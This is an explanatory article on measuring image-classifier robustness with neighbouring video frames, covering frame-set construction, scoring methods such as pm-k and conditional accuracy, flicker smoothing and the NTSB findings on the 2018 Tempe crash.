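# Testing image classifiers on video frames: natural variation over time as a measure of robustness

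## What it means to test an image classifier on video frames

An image classifier is a program that takes a single picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "squirrel" or "bicycle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many pictures that people have labelled. Given a new picture, the network computes a score for every label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the returned label matches the one people gave. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 classes.

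Networks overtook people on ImageNet around 2015, but their answers can still change when a picture changes in ways a person would barely notice. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues) both use ordinary video to measure this weakness. A tester picks one frame from a video, the anchor frame, and collects neighbouring frames from a fraction of a second before and after it that show the same object. The anchor and the neighbours judged similar to it make up a frame set. The classifier labels each frame as if it were an unrelated photograph, and the tester checks whether the labels change between frames.

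Robustness here means how well a model maintains its performance when its input changes. Often the change is a distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the test images. Researchers can create a shift artificially by adding a synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or a colour shift, to a photograph. Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce and to adjust in strength. But researchers have to choose which ones to test, and a model trained on a corruption can outperform people on it while remaining fragile to other changes. A natural shift is one that occurs in unedited images. Adversarial examples are at the opposite extreme, since someone searches for a tiny alteration that makes the model fail.

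Neighbouring frames are a convenient source of natural change because the right answer is rarely in doubt. If the anchor shows a squirrel, the frame a fifteenth of a second later almost always shows the same squirrel. The two frames also look very similar to people, so nobody can easily blame a wrong answer on the second frame being harder. Nobody designed the changes, which come from events such as the squirrel turning its head or the camera shaking, and the test includes them in whatever mixture the footage contains.

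Nearby video frames usually look alike, but during a fast pan an object can blur or leave the picture within a few frames. Shankar and colleagues therefore had people review every pair of frames and remove the dissimilar ones. The frames are also not strictly unedited, since compression software alters them before testers receive them.

### Two questions that look like one

A poor result on video frames may mean that the classifier does worse on frames than on photographs, or that its answers change within a frame set. People often confuse the two, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them.

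Comparing a classifier's accuracy on video frames with its accuracy on photographs measures a distribution shift between two collections of images, not the effect of change over time. When Gu and colleagues ran 12 network designs trained on ImageNet on YouTube frames without further training, accuracy fell by 27% on average. They could have found a similar fall using only one frame from each video.

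A classifier's consistency within a frame set is separate from its accuracy. A classifier that labels every frame of a squirrel video "rabbit" is consistent but scores zero on that video. Another might label nine frames in ten correctly, with its errors so widely scattered that almost every video contains one. Improving one property need not improve the other. On one of their two datasets, Shankar and colleagues raised accuracy considerably by further training on video, but the drop within frame sets stayed the same.

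Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, supply bookkeeping that makes the distinction exact. They work with pairs consisting of a clean image and an altered copy, but the same sorting fits an anchor and one of its neighbours. Suppose a tester has 1,000 such pairs, with these invented results:

| Anchor, then neighbour | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right, then right | 740 |
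| Right, then wrong (a harmful flip) | 60 |
| Wrong, then right (a correction) | 60 |
| Wrong both times, same label | 100 |
| Wrong both times, different labels | 40 |

Accuracy is (740 + 60) / 1,000 = 80% on both the anchors and the neighbours. The fall in accuracy equals harmful flips minus corrections, which here is 60 − 60 = 0. Yet the predicted label changed in 60 + 60 + 40 = 160 pairs, or 16%.

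We should expect this cancelling with video frames. Gu and colleagues point out that neighbouring frames come from the same distribution as their anchors and are equally hard to classify. So if the tester picks anchors at random, harmful flips and corrections should roughly balance, and total accuracy will be almost the same on anchors and neighbours however unsteady the model is. To detect the unsteadiness, the tester has to compare the result on each neighbour with the result on its own anchor.

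### Flicker and the cost of smoothing it

Flicker is a change in the classifier's answer between frames that look the same to a person. It includes switches from one wrong label to another, but not switches that follow a real change in the scene.

An image classifier is prone to flicker because it uses no information from earlier frames. *Instant Video Models* (Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which software passes frames to the model one by one and each output is independent of the one before. This approach is practical because image collections are more varied and easier to obtain than video collections, and training on them takes far less computing. But if "squirrel" scores 0.46 on one frame and "rabbit" scores 0.44, a slight change in either score on the next frame can change the answer. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that shifting an image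 by a single pixel can change the scores considerably.

Object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, have a similar problem. They report an object only if its score exceeds a threshold. *Albireo* (2026), a system for running detectors on small devices, has to handle objects that stay in view but whose scores fall below the threshold from one frame to the next because of motion blur, a change of light or partial obstruction.

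The obvious remedy is to pool the answers over time, which works well for recorded video because software can use frames on both sides of the one it is labelling. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Emotional Expression Recognition* (2026) takes the median score over 101 frames centred on the current frame, so one odd frame has almost no influence. A live system would have to wait for the 50 frames after the current one, which would delay every answer by about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. In *LAMP* (2026), which tracks people across several cameras, the delay is adjustable, and averaging over a window of T frames can delay the output by up to T − 1 steps.

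A live system can avoid the wait by using past frames only. *BayesCrop* (2026), which reframes video automatically, does this in its real-time test with a window of 30 frames, and switches to 90 frames from both sides for recorded video, where it gets stronger smoothing. Past-only smoothing still has a cost, which is easiest to see in the simplest method that Dutson and colleagues discuss, the exponential moving average:

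smoothed score now = β × raw score now + (1 − β) × smoothed score one frame ago

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.2 and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, so that the raw score for "pedestrian" jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The smoothed score reaches 0.49 on the third frame and 0.59 on the fourth, so a system that requires a score above 0.5 changes its answer on the fourth frame. If β is 0.05, the answer changes on the fourteenth frame, nearly half a second after the pedestrian appears. A smaller β suppresses more flicker but delays the response to real events, and at β = 0 the first answer never changes.

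That last case is perfectly stable, so stability alone is a poor goal. Dutson and colleagues train add-on modules for image models with a penalty that adds the error on each frame to a weight λ times the change between successive outputs. They prove, for suitable measures of error, that the correct outputs still have the lowest penalty if λ is below 1/2. If λ exceeds τ − 1, where τ is the number of frames in the sequence, repeating the first output has the lowest penalty regardless of what happens in the scene. A useful test of flicker therefore has to measure accuracy as well as stability.

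Pooling also works best on isolated errors. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) uses a majority vote over 50 frames, on the reasoning that blur or poor light usually spoils only a few of them. If the classifier is wrong for two seconds straight, the vote will be wrong too. Pooling can add little even in a system designed around it. *WASABI* (2026), which labels road lanes, cut its flicker rate by 30%, from 0.0389 to 0.0271, with a combination of tracking, a ten-frame vote and other corrections. Without the tracking and the vote, the rate was 0.0278, so the other corrections alone produced nearly all of the improvement. *Albireo* keeps an object in its output for at most two missed detections, because windows of five or eight left boxes around objects that were no longer there, which lowered accuracy.

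### The Tempe crash

Delay matters most when a machine has to act on the label. Shankar and colleagues write that flickering classifications "have reportedly led to fatal autonomous vehicle collisions". This claim can be checked against the full public investigation of one death. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, report HAR-19-03).

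The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
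| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The right-hand column results from a design decision. The system predicted an object's path from a typical goal for objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already located it. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history. The system therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no past movement, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the system assigned her a vehicle's or bicycle's goal of traveling along the lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the SUV. By the time a prediction put her fully in the SUV's path, 1.2 seconds remained,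 and the design then suppressed braking for one of those seconds.

NTSB traces the labels in its timeline to radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so the changes in those labels were not flicker in an image classifier, although cameras also helped the system classify objects. The woman was moving and the SUV was approaching her at about 44 miles an hour, so successive readings differed more than neighbouring frames in a test would.

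NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the changing labels either. NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the vehicle's operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A separate finding covers the labelling: Uber had not adequately managed the risk from a system that could not classify the pedestrian correctly or predict her path. The unstable labels contributed to the crash, but "led to" is too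 strong because several other safeguards should have prevented it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. It also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation cannot show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself. Still, the earlier design shows that the harm from a changed label depends heavily on how the rest of the system responds to it.

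### Models that take whole clips

Other models take a whole clip as input instead of a single frame. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process for these clip classifiers, which mostly recognise actions. Software samples one or more clips from a video, the model scores each clip, and the software combines the scores into one label for the video. A robustness test then alters the video and checks whether the label stays the same. Because the model doesn't label each frame, this test can't detect labels that flicker from one frame to the next.

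*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) ran models that label every pixel of an image on drone footage, one frame at a time. Between consecutive sampled frames, 15.7% to 29.5% of pixels changed label, depending on the method. Some of these changes occurred because the drone moved, so the same pixel covered a different patch of ground. In a further comparison, correcting one model's output for the camera's motion reduced the average share of pixels that changed label across five scenes from 30.3% to 26.2%, so most of the changes remained.

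*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tested whether five open-weight vision-language models, which receive a whole sequence at once, could tell if two adjacent frames had been swapped. An image classifier could not attempt this task because it labels each frame separately, so swapping two frames only swaps their labels. The five models generally did little better than chance (50%), and the best accuracy was 57.4%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on a smaller sample. When the researchers replaced a frame with random noise instead, the best model detected this up to 99.6% of the time, which suggests that the difficulty was in relating the frames to one another.

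## Choosing footage and building frame sets

Testing a classifier on video frames requires labelled footage, a rule for picking anchor frames and their neighbours, and some assurance that the neighbours resemble their anchors. Gu and colleagues built one large collection using only software. Shankar and colleagues built two smaller ones, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, and had people review every pair.

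| | Gu and colleagues | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source footage | YouTube-BoundingBoxes | ImageNet-Vid | YouTube-BoundingBoxes |
| Anchors | 56,209 | 1,109 | 2,030 |
| Neighbours sought per anchor | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Frames per second | 15 | The video's own rate | The video's own rate |
| Classes | 23 | 30 | 22 |
| Human review of pairs | No | Yes | Yes |

The difference in size is smaller than it looks, because Gu and colleagues' 56,209 anchors include the ones they used to train their models. They measured robustness on only part of the collection.

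### Source videos and anchors

YouTube-BoundingBoxes contains about 380,000 clips of roughly 19 seconds each. Popular videos tend to have good lighting, centred subjects and steady cameras, so Real, Shlens and colleagues (2017), in *YouTube-BoundingBoxes*, took only videos with fewer than 100 views. They also used software to discard slide shows and heavily edited footage. This process found too few clips for uncommon classes, so they ran image classifiers over the videos and dropped those unlikely to contain any of the objects they wanted. Selecting footage this way could favour objects that classifiers already recognise easily. To limit that risk, they set the classifiers' thresholds low and had people reject the many false positives.

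Researchers often use ImageNet-Vid to train video object detectors. Its labels cover all 30 classes in every frame, whereas YouTube-BoundingBoxes has labels for only one frame per second. Most neighbours of a YouTube anchor therefore have no label, and Gu and colleagues assumed that the anchor's label still applied. That assumption is usually safe over a third of a second, but Real and colleagues report frames where the object is missing even though the surrounding frames contain it. Their annotators could also mark an object that they recognised only from the rest of the clip, which a classifier given a single frame doesn't see.

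Both teams picked their anchors at random. Earlier work had relied on a few hand-picked videos, which can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. Gu and colleagues divided the videos into continuous shots of a single object and took at most one anchor from each shot, while Shankar and colleagues took one from each video, so a long video could not dominate the results. Random selection leaves rare classes with few anchors. *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of Shankar and colleagues' paper, reports that only 24 of Gu and colleagues' anchors contain a zebra and that YTBB-Robust has only four zebra anchors. Four anchors are too few to give a meaningful accuracy figure for zebras.

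The anchors in YTBB-Robust are a subset of Gu and colleagues' anchors, so any labelling problem the reviewers found in that subset is probably present in the larger collection too.

### The time window

Five frames at 15 frames a second span a third of a second, as do ten frames at 30 frames a second. So the two designs usually extend equally far from the anchor, but Shankar and colleagues sample the interval twice as densely. The denser sampling matters for their main score, pm-k accuracy, because a single wrong answer in a frame set makes the whole set count as a failure.

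A window counted in frames instead of seconds covers different lengths of time in different videos. The ImageNet-Vid videos run at 9 to 59 frames a second, with a median of 29, so ten frames last 1.1 seconds at the slowest rate and 0.17 seconds at the fastest. Gu and colleagues avoided this by extracting all frames at the same rate. They also used only segments at least 666 milliseconds long, enough for five neighbours on each side. In the other two collections, an anchor near the start or end of a video has fewer than 20 candidates.

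### Matching ImageNet's labels to the video's labels

A classifier trained on ImageNet assigns one of 1,000 labels, many of them very specific, while the video collections use a few dozen broad ones. Gu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training all their models on the YouTube anchors with the YouTube classes, so they tested network designs rather than the ready-made classifiers that people download.

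Shankar and colleagues wanted to test ready-made classifiers, so they matched the video labels to ImageNet classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from specific to general. Since a beagle is a kind of dog, the answer "beagle" counts as correct for a frame labelled "dog". The 30 ImageNet-Vid classes cover 293 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Of the 23 YouTube-BoundingBoxes classes, "skateboard" has no counterpart in ImageNet, and the other 22 cover 229 ImageNet classes.

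The translation makes the test more lenient. If a classifier predicts "beagle" on the anchor and "basset hound" on the next frame, both predictions become "dog", so the results don't measure flicker between closely related labels. ImageNet-Vid has no match for 707 of the ImageNet classes. A tester can count a prediction from one of these classes, such as "teapot", as an error, or can ignore them and take the highest score among the other 293. Ignoring them can only raise accuracy, so anyone reporting results should specify which rule they used.

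Translating 1,000 classes into 30 broad ones does not explain the fall in accuracy on neighbouring frames. Shankar and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, directly on the 30 classes. It scored 61.0% on the anchors and 44.9% on the pm-k measure, a drop of 16.1 points (their table gives 15.1, apparently a subtraction error). The ordinary ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes and uses the translation, dropped by 15.0 points.

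Some frames have several correct labels, for example when a dog stands beside a bicycle. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, this was true of 1,578 of 22,668 frames, or 7%. Shankar and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any of these labels. This is sensible for a classifier that can give only one answer, but it works only if the labels are complete.

To save annotators' time on YouTube-BoundingBoxes, Real and colleagues concentrated on clips that usually contain one class and did not label everything else in view. They found that a detector scored poorly on "person", partly because unlabelled people appeared in clips chosen for other objects. Shankar and colleagues had annotators inspect every YouTube anchor and add missing labels. They changed the labels on 834 (41%) of the 2,030 anchors they eventually accepted.

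Incomplete labels are a weakness in Gu and colleagues' collection. Suppose a frame shows a cyclist and its only label is "bicycle". A model that answers "bicycle" on the anchor and "person" on the neighbour is right both times, but the test records a failure. Such cases probably account for some of the unsteadiness that Gu and colleagues measured, though the share of incomplete labels alone isn't enough to tell how much. The models were trained on the same single labels, and may have learned to favour the ones that annotators chose.

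### Reviewing the pairs

Four expert annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs, each with an anchor and one candidate neighbour. For each pair, an annotator judged whether the label was correct and whether the two frames were similar. Under the instructions, frames were not similar if there was significant motion between them or a significant change in background or blur. Annotators also had to reject a pair if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They could mark a pair "unsure".

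The annotators saw one pair of frames at a time to guard against change blindness, people's tendency to miss even large changes between views. Someone watching the whole clip might follow a dog from one frame to the next and not notice that its face had disappeared.

Afterwards the annotators jointly reviewed every pair that one of them had marked as dissimilar, wrongly labelled or unsure. They kept a frame only if at least three of the four considered it similar to its anchor. Because the review covered only these marked pairs, it could correct mistaken rejections but not mistaken acceptances. Some dissimilar pairs may therefore remain, which would make classifiers look slightly less robust than they are.

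| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

Most of the rejected pairs seem to have come from frame sets that the review threw out entirely, for example because the anchor was blurred or mislabelled. On ImageNet-Vid, the team discarded 205 anchors. If these had the average number of neighbours (just under 20), they accounted for about 4,060 of the 4,959 rejected pairs, and the review removed only about 4% of the remaining anchors' neighbours. The same estimate for YTBB-Robust gives 2%. The overall rejection rate of about one in five on ImageNet-Vid therefore probably overstates how often a neighbour looks too different from its anchor.

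### How much the review changed the results

Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on frames from the matching video collection, then compared its results before and after review.

| | Accuracy on anchors | pm-k accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid, before review | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 points |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, after review | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 points |
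| YouTube, before review | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 points |
| YTBB-Robust, after review | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 points |

The drops here are one column subtracted from the other. When comparing results before and after review, Shankar and colleagues report drops of 14.4 and 8.9 for the reviewed sets, but elsewhere in the paper they report 14.6 and 8.2 for the same model.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that the classifier's errors come from a lack of robustness and not from large differences between frames. The figures mostly support this conclusion. After reviewers removed dissimilar frames, about nine tenths of the drop in accuracy remained on ImageNet-Vid and four fifths on YouTube, which suggests that those frames did not cause most of the failures. Review also reduced errors most among frames far from the anchor, where large changes are most likely.

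Still, the review raised accuracy on the anchors by more than four points on both collections, a larger change than it made to the drop. An unreviewed collection can therefore give a roughly correct estimate of unsteadiness while noticeably understating the model's accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone relying on Gu and colleagues' collection, though they used a different score, which review could affect differently.

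### Does video compression cause the errors?

Compression is an obvious possible cause of classifier errors on individual frames. Dutson and colleagues list compression artefacts among the defects that can make a model's output unstable and wrong. Video software saves space by storing most frames as changes to other frames. An i-frame is stored complete, a p-frame refers back to earlier frames, and a b-frame refers to earlier and later ones. If some types look worse than others, a classifier might fail on the worse frames, which are exactly the ones pm-k accuracy would pick out.

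Shankar and colleagues removed each frame type in turn and retested the fine-tuned ResNet-152. Subtracting the number of anchors left after each removal from the total of 1,109 gives 694 p-frames, 410 b-frames and only five i-frames.

| Type removed | Share of anchors | Anchors left | Accuracy on anchors | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,109 | 84.8% | 14.6 points |
| i-frames | 0.5% | 1,104 | 84.7% | 14.4 points |
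| b-frames | 37% | 699 | 85.4% | 12.2 points |
| p-frames | 63% | 415 | 83.9% | 10.2 points |

They call the differences modest and conclude that compression isn't a significant cause. But the drop is almost a third smaller without p-frames, which deserves an explanation.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. In 95% of random draws of 415 from the 1,109 frame sets, the drop would be between about 12 and 17 points, well above the observed 10.2. But these 415 sets were not drawn at random. Some video software never produces b-frames, and a video without them would lose its anchor unless that anchor was one of the rare i-frames. The remaining sets come mostly from videos made with other equipment or settings, and those videos may be easier.

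A more mechanical explanation is that removing p-frames also removes neighbours from the sets that remain, which leaves fewer chances to find an error. If every neighbour independently had a 1% chance of a wrong answer, 18% of sets with 20 neighbours would contain at least one error, but only 10% of sets with ten neighbours would. Real errors tend to cluster in time, so the effect would be weaker in practice but in the same direction. The table fits this explanation rather well. Removing 0.5% of frames lowers the drop by 0.2 points, removing 37% lowers it by 2.4 and removing 63% by 4.4, which is close to a constant rate.

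The drop shrank when b-frames were removed, which also counts against the simplest explanation based on image quality, that p-frames are damaged. If they were, removing the b-frames would have left almost only damaged frames, and the drop should not have shrunk. Image quality may still explain the drop if the classifier is affected by the alternation between frame types, each with its own slight artefacts. Removing either type would then make the sets more uniform and reduce the drop, as the table shows.

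To help separate these explanations, a tester could keep the same 415 anchors with all their neighbours, measure the drop, then delete neighbours at random until each set is as small as it was without p-frames, and measure again. If the drop was already near 10 before any neighbours were deleted, the cause would lie in the videos or the type of the anchors. If it fell to about 10.2 only after the deletions, that would suggest set size was the cause. If it stayed well above 10.2, frame type would matter.

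Shankar and colleagues have other evidence against the compression explanation. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, accuracy dropped by 15.6 points for a ResNet-50 trained with JPEG-compressed images, which have related artefacts, and by 15.0 points for the ordinary version. If compression damage were the main problem, training on similar damage should have reduced the drop. Their conclusion is probably right, but the frame-type table supports it less strongly than they suggest.

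### Does the frame rate matter?

Shankar and colleagues tested the same ResNet-152 separately on videos at 25, 29 and 30 frames a second, which make up 89% of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Accuracy dropped by 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points respectively. The 30-frame group had the largest drop even though ten frames cover the most time at 25 frames a second, so the length of the window doesn't seem to explain the differences. The 30-frame group also had much lower accuracy on its anchors (78.3%, against more than 87% for the other two), which suggests that it contains harder videos. With only 300 to 400 videos per group, differences of this size could also be chance.

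The check covers only a narrow range of durations, since ten frames last 0.40 seconds at 25 frames a second and 0.33 seconds at 30. It doesn't show what happens in the videos with the lowest frame rates, where the window is about three times as long. These videos are at most a small part of the collection, so they can't have affected the overall result much, but they could matter more in a new collection with more varied frame rates.

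### Building a new set today

Google Research's *BoundingBoxes Dataset* provides YouTube-BoundingBoxes as four text files that identify each frame by its YouTube video and its time in milliseconds. Users have to obtain the footage themselves, though Buckler's *YouTube BoundingBox* provides scripts for downloading and cutting the videos. If an uploader deletes a video, later users can't get its frames. Two teams that download the collection in different years may therefore test on different frames, so a new model's score isn't strictly comparable with a published one. The remedy is to rerun an older model on the surviving frames and compare the new model with that result.

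Saving the frames would solve the problem, but people don't have the right to republish a video just because it is public. A tester who plans to share a collection should choose footage whose licence allows redistribution, and record the licence with each video. Recording new footage avoids the licensing problem, if the people in it agree.

Several recent teams have recorded their own footage, though for other purposes. *PEDESTRIAN* (2025) contains 82,120 frames of obstacles on pavements, filmed with two phones, with records of the lighting conditions. One phone recorded 60 frames a second and the other 30, so it is better to define the window in seconds, because ten frames last twice as long on the slower phone. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) has 284 clips from smart glasses, which its makers reviewed by hand for questions about moving objects, not for similarity between frames. *Not all Views are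 Created Equal* (2024) studies changes of viewpoint using Common Objects in 3D, a collection of 1.5 million images of about 19,000 objects filmed by crowd workers. The workers walked all the way round each object, so the camera's movement accounts for far more of the change than it would in casual footage.

None of these is a ready-made replacement for the reviewed sets of Shankar and colleagues. To build frame sets from such footage, a tester should pick one anchor at random from each video, without consulting the models under test. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) takes the alternative approach with edited images instead of video, forming groups according to whether a chosen model's answers change. Such groups are useful for studying and repairing failures, but they can't be used to measure how often the model fails on ordinary images.

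The next step is to label every object in view that belongs to one of the test's classes, and then to review the pairs. At ten seconds a pair, four annotators splitting 71,660 pairs would each have needed about 50 hours. Good records of the camera's position can replace some of this review. The drone study described earlier, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, relied on such records, together with depth data, for its correction. This approach doesn't catch wrong labels or objects that turn away from the camera, so people would still need to check at least a sample of the pairs.

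The number of sets needed depends on the size of the difference the tester hopes to detect. For a drop of about 15 points, the margin of error is about 2 points either way with 1,000 sets and 3.5 points with 400. Adding neighbouring frames to existing sets does little to narrow the margin, because frames from one video are so alike.

Overlap with training data is harder to deal with. Real and colleagues made sure that no video contributed frames to both training and test data. Every new collection should follow the same rule, because a random split of frames would put near-copies on both sides. A tester using a ready-made model has to search its training images for near-copies of the test frames, if those images are available. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) demonstrates one way to do this search on medical images. For each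 of 35 test frames, software looked for the training image with the most matching details in a consistent geometric arrangement, and found a match for 26.

Six of the nine ultrasound frames without a true match seemed at first to have one, because the scanner's rulers and borders looked the same in many images. Comparing only the central part of each picture revealed these false matches. Channel logos and captions could cause the same problem in a search of YouTube frames. Some of the ultrasound frames were also mirror images, so it makes sense to search for mirrored copies too.

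Comparing every frame of long videos would take a lot of computation. *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection* (2026) reduces each video to a few representative frames, chosen so that every other frame resembles at least one of them, and compares those. The method deliberately allows false alarms so that it misses fewer copies, and a person then checks the results. It works less well when one video appears as a small picture inside another. When a developer keeps its training images secret, testers cannot search them for copies, and the safest choice is footage recorded after the model's training ended.

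The last check is to run the same frames twice, which takes only minutes. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) did this with two models that answer questions about videos, and 2.34% and 3.67% of their answers changed, although the frames, questions and settings were identical. Tiny differences in how the graphics processors carried out the arithmetic caused the changes. Within a single run, repeated inputs always produced the same answer, so a tester should process each anchor in the same run as its neighbours. An ordinary image classifier may vary much less, but a tester should still measure the variation before attributing any flicker to the frames.

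## Scoring a classifier across neighbouring frames

After a classifier labels every frame in every frame set, the tester must reduce thousands of right and wrong answers to a few numbers. The choice of score can change the result severalfold. Gu and colleagues found losses of about 3% and Shankar and colleagues about 16 points, although both teams looked at frames within roughly a third of a second of the anchor.

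### Conditional accuracy

Gu and colleagues start from the anchors that the classifier labels correctly and measure how often it is also right on a neighbouring frame:

conditional accuracy = P( f(x′) = y | f(x) = y )

Here f is the classifier, x is the anchor, x′ is one of its neighbours and y is the correct label. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". A tester estimates the probability by counting. In the 1,000 invented pairs described earlier, the classifier was right on 800 anchors, and in 740 of those pairs it was right on the neighbour too. Its conditional accuracy was therefore 740 / 800 = 92.5%.

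Total accuracy in that example was 80% on both anchors and neighbours, so subtracting one from the other would give zero. Gu and colleagues therefore rejected subtraction, the simpler method used in relative corruption error, a score for synthetic corruptions. They calculated conditional accuracy separately for each time gap, from one to five fifteenths of a second, and averaged the five figures to get one score per model. The models got both frames right more often when the frames were closer in time.

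This score evaluates each classifier only on the anchors it labels correctly, so different classifiers are tested on different frames. A classifier that is right on 60% of anchors has probably succeeded on the easy ones, whose neighbours are easy too, while one that is right on 90% is also scored on harder footage. This may make the weaker classifier look too stable in comparison. A tester comparing two models can avoid this by using only the anchors that both label correctly.

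### pm-k accuracy

Shankar and colleagues use a much stricter score. A frame set passes only if the classifier is right on every neighbour in it:

pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ max { L(f(b), yᵢ) : b in Sₖ(aᵢ) }

N is the number of frame sets, and i numbers them from 1 to N. The anchor of set i is aᵢ, and its correct label is yᵢ. Sₖ(aᵢ) contains the neighbours that reviewers accepted within k frames before or after the anchor, and b is any one of them. L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its maximum over a set is therefore 1 if the classifier makes any mistake in that set, and the sum counts the sets that contain a mistake. If 450 of 1,000 sets contain a mistake, pm-k accuracy is 55%. Shankar and colleagues set k to 10, which allows up to 20 neighbours per anchor.

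They adapted the idea from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which made k randomly rotated and shifted copies of a photograph and kept the copy on which the classifier did worst. In this "worst-of-k" method, k is the number of copies, whereas in pm-k it is a distance in frames. If Sₖ contains every image within some small numerical distance of the anchor, the formula matches the usual measure of resistance to adversarial examples.

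Read literally, the formula leaves out the anchor, so a set would pass even if the classifier failed on the anchor alone, which is odd for a measure of consistency. Adding the anchor to Sₖ fixes this and ensures that pm-k accuracy never exceeds accuracy on the anchors. Anyone publishing a score should say whether Sₖ included the anchor.

A classifier's pm-k accuracy can never rise as k increases, because a larger k can only add frames to a set. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that distant frames are harder than near ones. To test that, a tester should calculate conditional accuracy at each exact gap, as Gu and colleagues did.

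The accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the anchors minus pm-k accuracy, can be small for a weak model because its anchor accuracy is already low. A model that falls from 80% to 68% drops by 12 points and one that falls from 40% to 34% drops by six, yet both lose 15% of their anchor accuracy. Effective robustness is meant to address this problem.

### The answer-change rate

Both of these scores require correct labels. Without labels, a tester can still count how often the classifier's answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined such a rate for sequences of images made by altering a photograph slightly, and called it the flip probability:

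answer-change rate = 1 / (m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ]

There are m sequences of n frames each, and xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, with j running from 2 to n. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gives different labels to a frame and the one before it, and 0 otherwise. In some sequences, each image is a separate noisy copy of the original photograph. The order of these copies has no meaning, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each copy with the original instead.

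A tester can compare the classifier's answer on each video frame with its answer on either the previous frame or the anchor. Suppose the answer switches from "squirrel" to "rabbit" five frames after the anchor and never switches back. The tester would count one change when comparing with the previous frame, but a change on every frame from the fifth onward when comparing with the anchor.

A changed answer may reflect a tiny movement in two nearly equal scores or a collapse in the classifier's confidence. To tell these apart, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, also report the average change in the probability that the network gives to its original top answer. The two measures can differ a good deal. When Azulay and Weiss shifted a cropped image by one pixel, the ResNet-50 from the software package Keras changed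 its answer more than twice as often as the one from another package, PyTorch (14% of the time against 6.1%), but its average change in probability was only 45% larger (0.058 against 0.040).

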